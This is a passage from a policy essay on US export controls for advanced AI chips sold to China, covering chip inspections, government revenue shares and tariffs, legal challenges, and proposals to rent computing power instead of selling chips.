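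This is right about the AEC, whose failures at Apollo came from its checks and prices. But a shell company that has sold its chips will not be there to pay the charge, so the government would have to take a deposit. At $200,000 a chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have to put up $2 billion, which few honest firms could afford. The government could also demand a deposit without owning the chips, by making it a condition of an export licence. Congress might have to authorise that, since export law forbids fees for licences and exporters could argue that a forfeited deposit was a fee.

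### The cost of counting and the cost of owning

Checking every chip would take fewer inspectors than the size of the trade suggests. In 21 licence applications, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If an inspector can open and test 25 eight-chip servers a day, counting 3.4 million chips once would take 17,000 working days, or about 77 inspectors for a year. Counting them every two months, as the Atomic Energy Commission required for large holdings of highly enriched uranium from 1973, would take about 460 inspectors.

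If each inspector cost $300,000 a year in pay and travel, the 460 would cost about $140 million. That is nearly three-quarters of the bureau's 2025 budget, but less than 0.1 percent of what the chips would be worth at $50,000 each. Checking random samples would cost far less. The expense is a reason to give the bureau more money, and it would be about the same whether or not the government owned the chips.

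Inspectors would have to come often because chips have short working lives. Buyers replace them every three to four years, according to RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025). If a chip disappears the day after an annual count, the smuggler's customer can use it for a quarter to a third of its working life before the next count.

At that rate, between 850,000 and 1.1 million of the 3.4 million chips would be retired every year. A private owner can sell its old chips, but the government would have to either collect and destroy them or sell them and lose the protection of ownership while they were still useful. Chinese companies wanted millions of H200s even after Nvidia had released a better generation.

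Buying the chips would cost far more than counting them. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes networking equipment, was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At that rate, the government would need about $430 billion a year to buy everything. By contrast, the uranium-235 that Apollo received up to October 1965 was worth at most $176 million in the dollars of the time. The government would recover much of its money by renting out the chips, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the chips became obsolete sooner than expected.

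### A government that earns from the sales it licenses

A government that leased out chips would lose rent whenever it recalled them or turned a customer away. The AEC had a similar conflict of interest when it owned, promoted and regulated uranium. The US government does not own Nvidia's chips, but since 2025 it has claimed a share of the revenue from some of their sales in China.

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed for that market. Tom's Hardware reported that his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out whether this was legal and how to do it. According to Fortune (2025), by the end of the month no regulation had codified the arrangement, and Nvidia had made no H20 sales to China under it.

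Officials later gave a firmer legal form to the 25 percent share of H200 sales announced that December. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips on 14 January 2026. He exempted chips for American data centres, research, consumer products and various other domestic uses. H200s bound for China still incur the tariff because, since 15 January, the bureau has required laboratory tests that bring them from Taiwan into the United States.

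The government has probably collected little so far. By late August, Nvidia had only begun to ship H200s to China and still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. If the tariff applied to all of them at their sale price, it raised $600 million, about three times the bureau's annual budget. On 17 November, Nvidia confirmed that these shipments had stopped but gave no reason.

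The tariff has not given the public a reliable count of the chips either. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's reported sales of $2.4 billion are far too small to account for that many, since they would work out to only $4,000 per chip.

The legal objection is that the Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that the tariff is such a fee, collected by customs officers instead of licensing officers. Dong also thinks it may breach the Constitution's ban on export taxes. Defenders could reply that the tariff might also fall on some chips that stay in the United States, and that a chip made in the United States and sold to China would escape it. The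 Congressional Research Service found no court decisions interpreting the ban on fees and considered the outcome hard to predict.

It is also unclear who would sue. The chipmakers pay the tariff, but if they sued and won, the government could refuse their licences. Dong thinks rival chipmakers, cloud companies and American buyers facing higher prices could sue. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, but they asked only to see its records.

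Former officials also worry that the government is negotiating over national security decisions in return for revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. They say the United States previously refused to bargain with China over export controls. Dong argues that officials should decide licences on their merits, not to raise money. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the sales in January as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" under controlled conditions. A bureau spokesperson said the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants.

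By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips, or about a quarter. An agency interested only in revenue would probably have approved more. But the bureau did approve 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, companies that the Defense Department has linked to the Chinese military. They would probably have received none under the earlier presumption of denial. The totals are not enough to determine whether the money influenced that change of policy.

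The November 2026 rule on remote access also leaves the government's motives unclear. The bureau issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule restricts rentals, on which the government collects no tariff, and leaves open the licensed sales on which it does. That difference could reflect an interest in revenue, but it also has a plain security reason, because Chinese customers were renting chips more advanced than the ones they could buy.

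Congress may take some of the decision away from the executive. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. An earlier House bill, H.R. 6875, would have gone further by requiring a joint resolution of Congress to approve each licence for certain chips. That would remove the conflict of roles from individual decisions, but Congress would be slow to act on them.

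### Renting computing power instead of selling chips

Several researchers have proposed that American companies keep the chips and sell only the use of them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made this case in a RAND commentary a few days after Trump announced the 15 percent deal. They argued that selling a chip means losing control of it for good, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. The company can also check who its customers are, and each renewal gives the United States another chance to negotiate. They also expected more revenue, because Nvidia would sell the chips to an American cloud company, which would then earn rent on them.

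AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) extends the idea to other countries. Cloud companies could watch for very large training jobs and let customers use an American model without giving them its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A customer with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Egan and Heim would rent to China, but the essay's proposal would let the government bar Chinese customers altogether. The essay also discusses a suggestion by Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's policy on AI exports, that American AI developers build data centres abroad and run AI services there themselves. Ball feared that the United States might otherwise subsidise foreign data centres that ended up running Chinese models.

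Renting leaves both ownership and custody of the chips with a private company, which has a financial reason to notice if any go missing. A customer who never touches the chips cannot smuggle them, but can still use them for a forbidden purpose or pass the computing power to someone else. The cloud company loses income if it looks too closely. Renting therefore replaces the problem of counting chips with the harder problem of knowing who is using them and for what.

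Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that the United States should keep selling chips to China, because cutting off sales would push China to develop its own. Egan and Heim answer that rented computing power would meet the same demand. The evidence so far suggests that neither policy would change China's plans much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to have changed China's effort to replace American technology, and Beijing has restricted imports of the chip.

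American policy on renting has moved the other way, and a Chinese company that wants to rent on a large scale now needs a licence. The bureau could, however, use licences to impose the customer checks that Egan and Heim wanted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of the House's Remote Access Security Act, and that Washington still has to settle difficult questions of definition if it treats a cloud service as an export.

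The November rule covers chips already installed abroad, so it also gives the government some of the control a lessor would have. According to the National Law Review, for shipments made without a licence, the exporter must warn the buyer that a later switch to restricted rentals needs permission. The bureau can therefore restrict how firms use their own chips, but it still has to find out when the use has changed.
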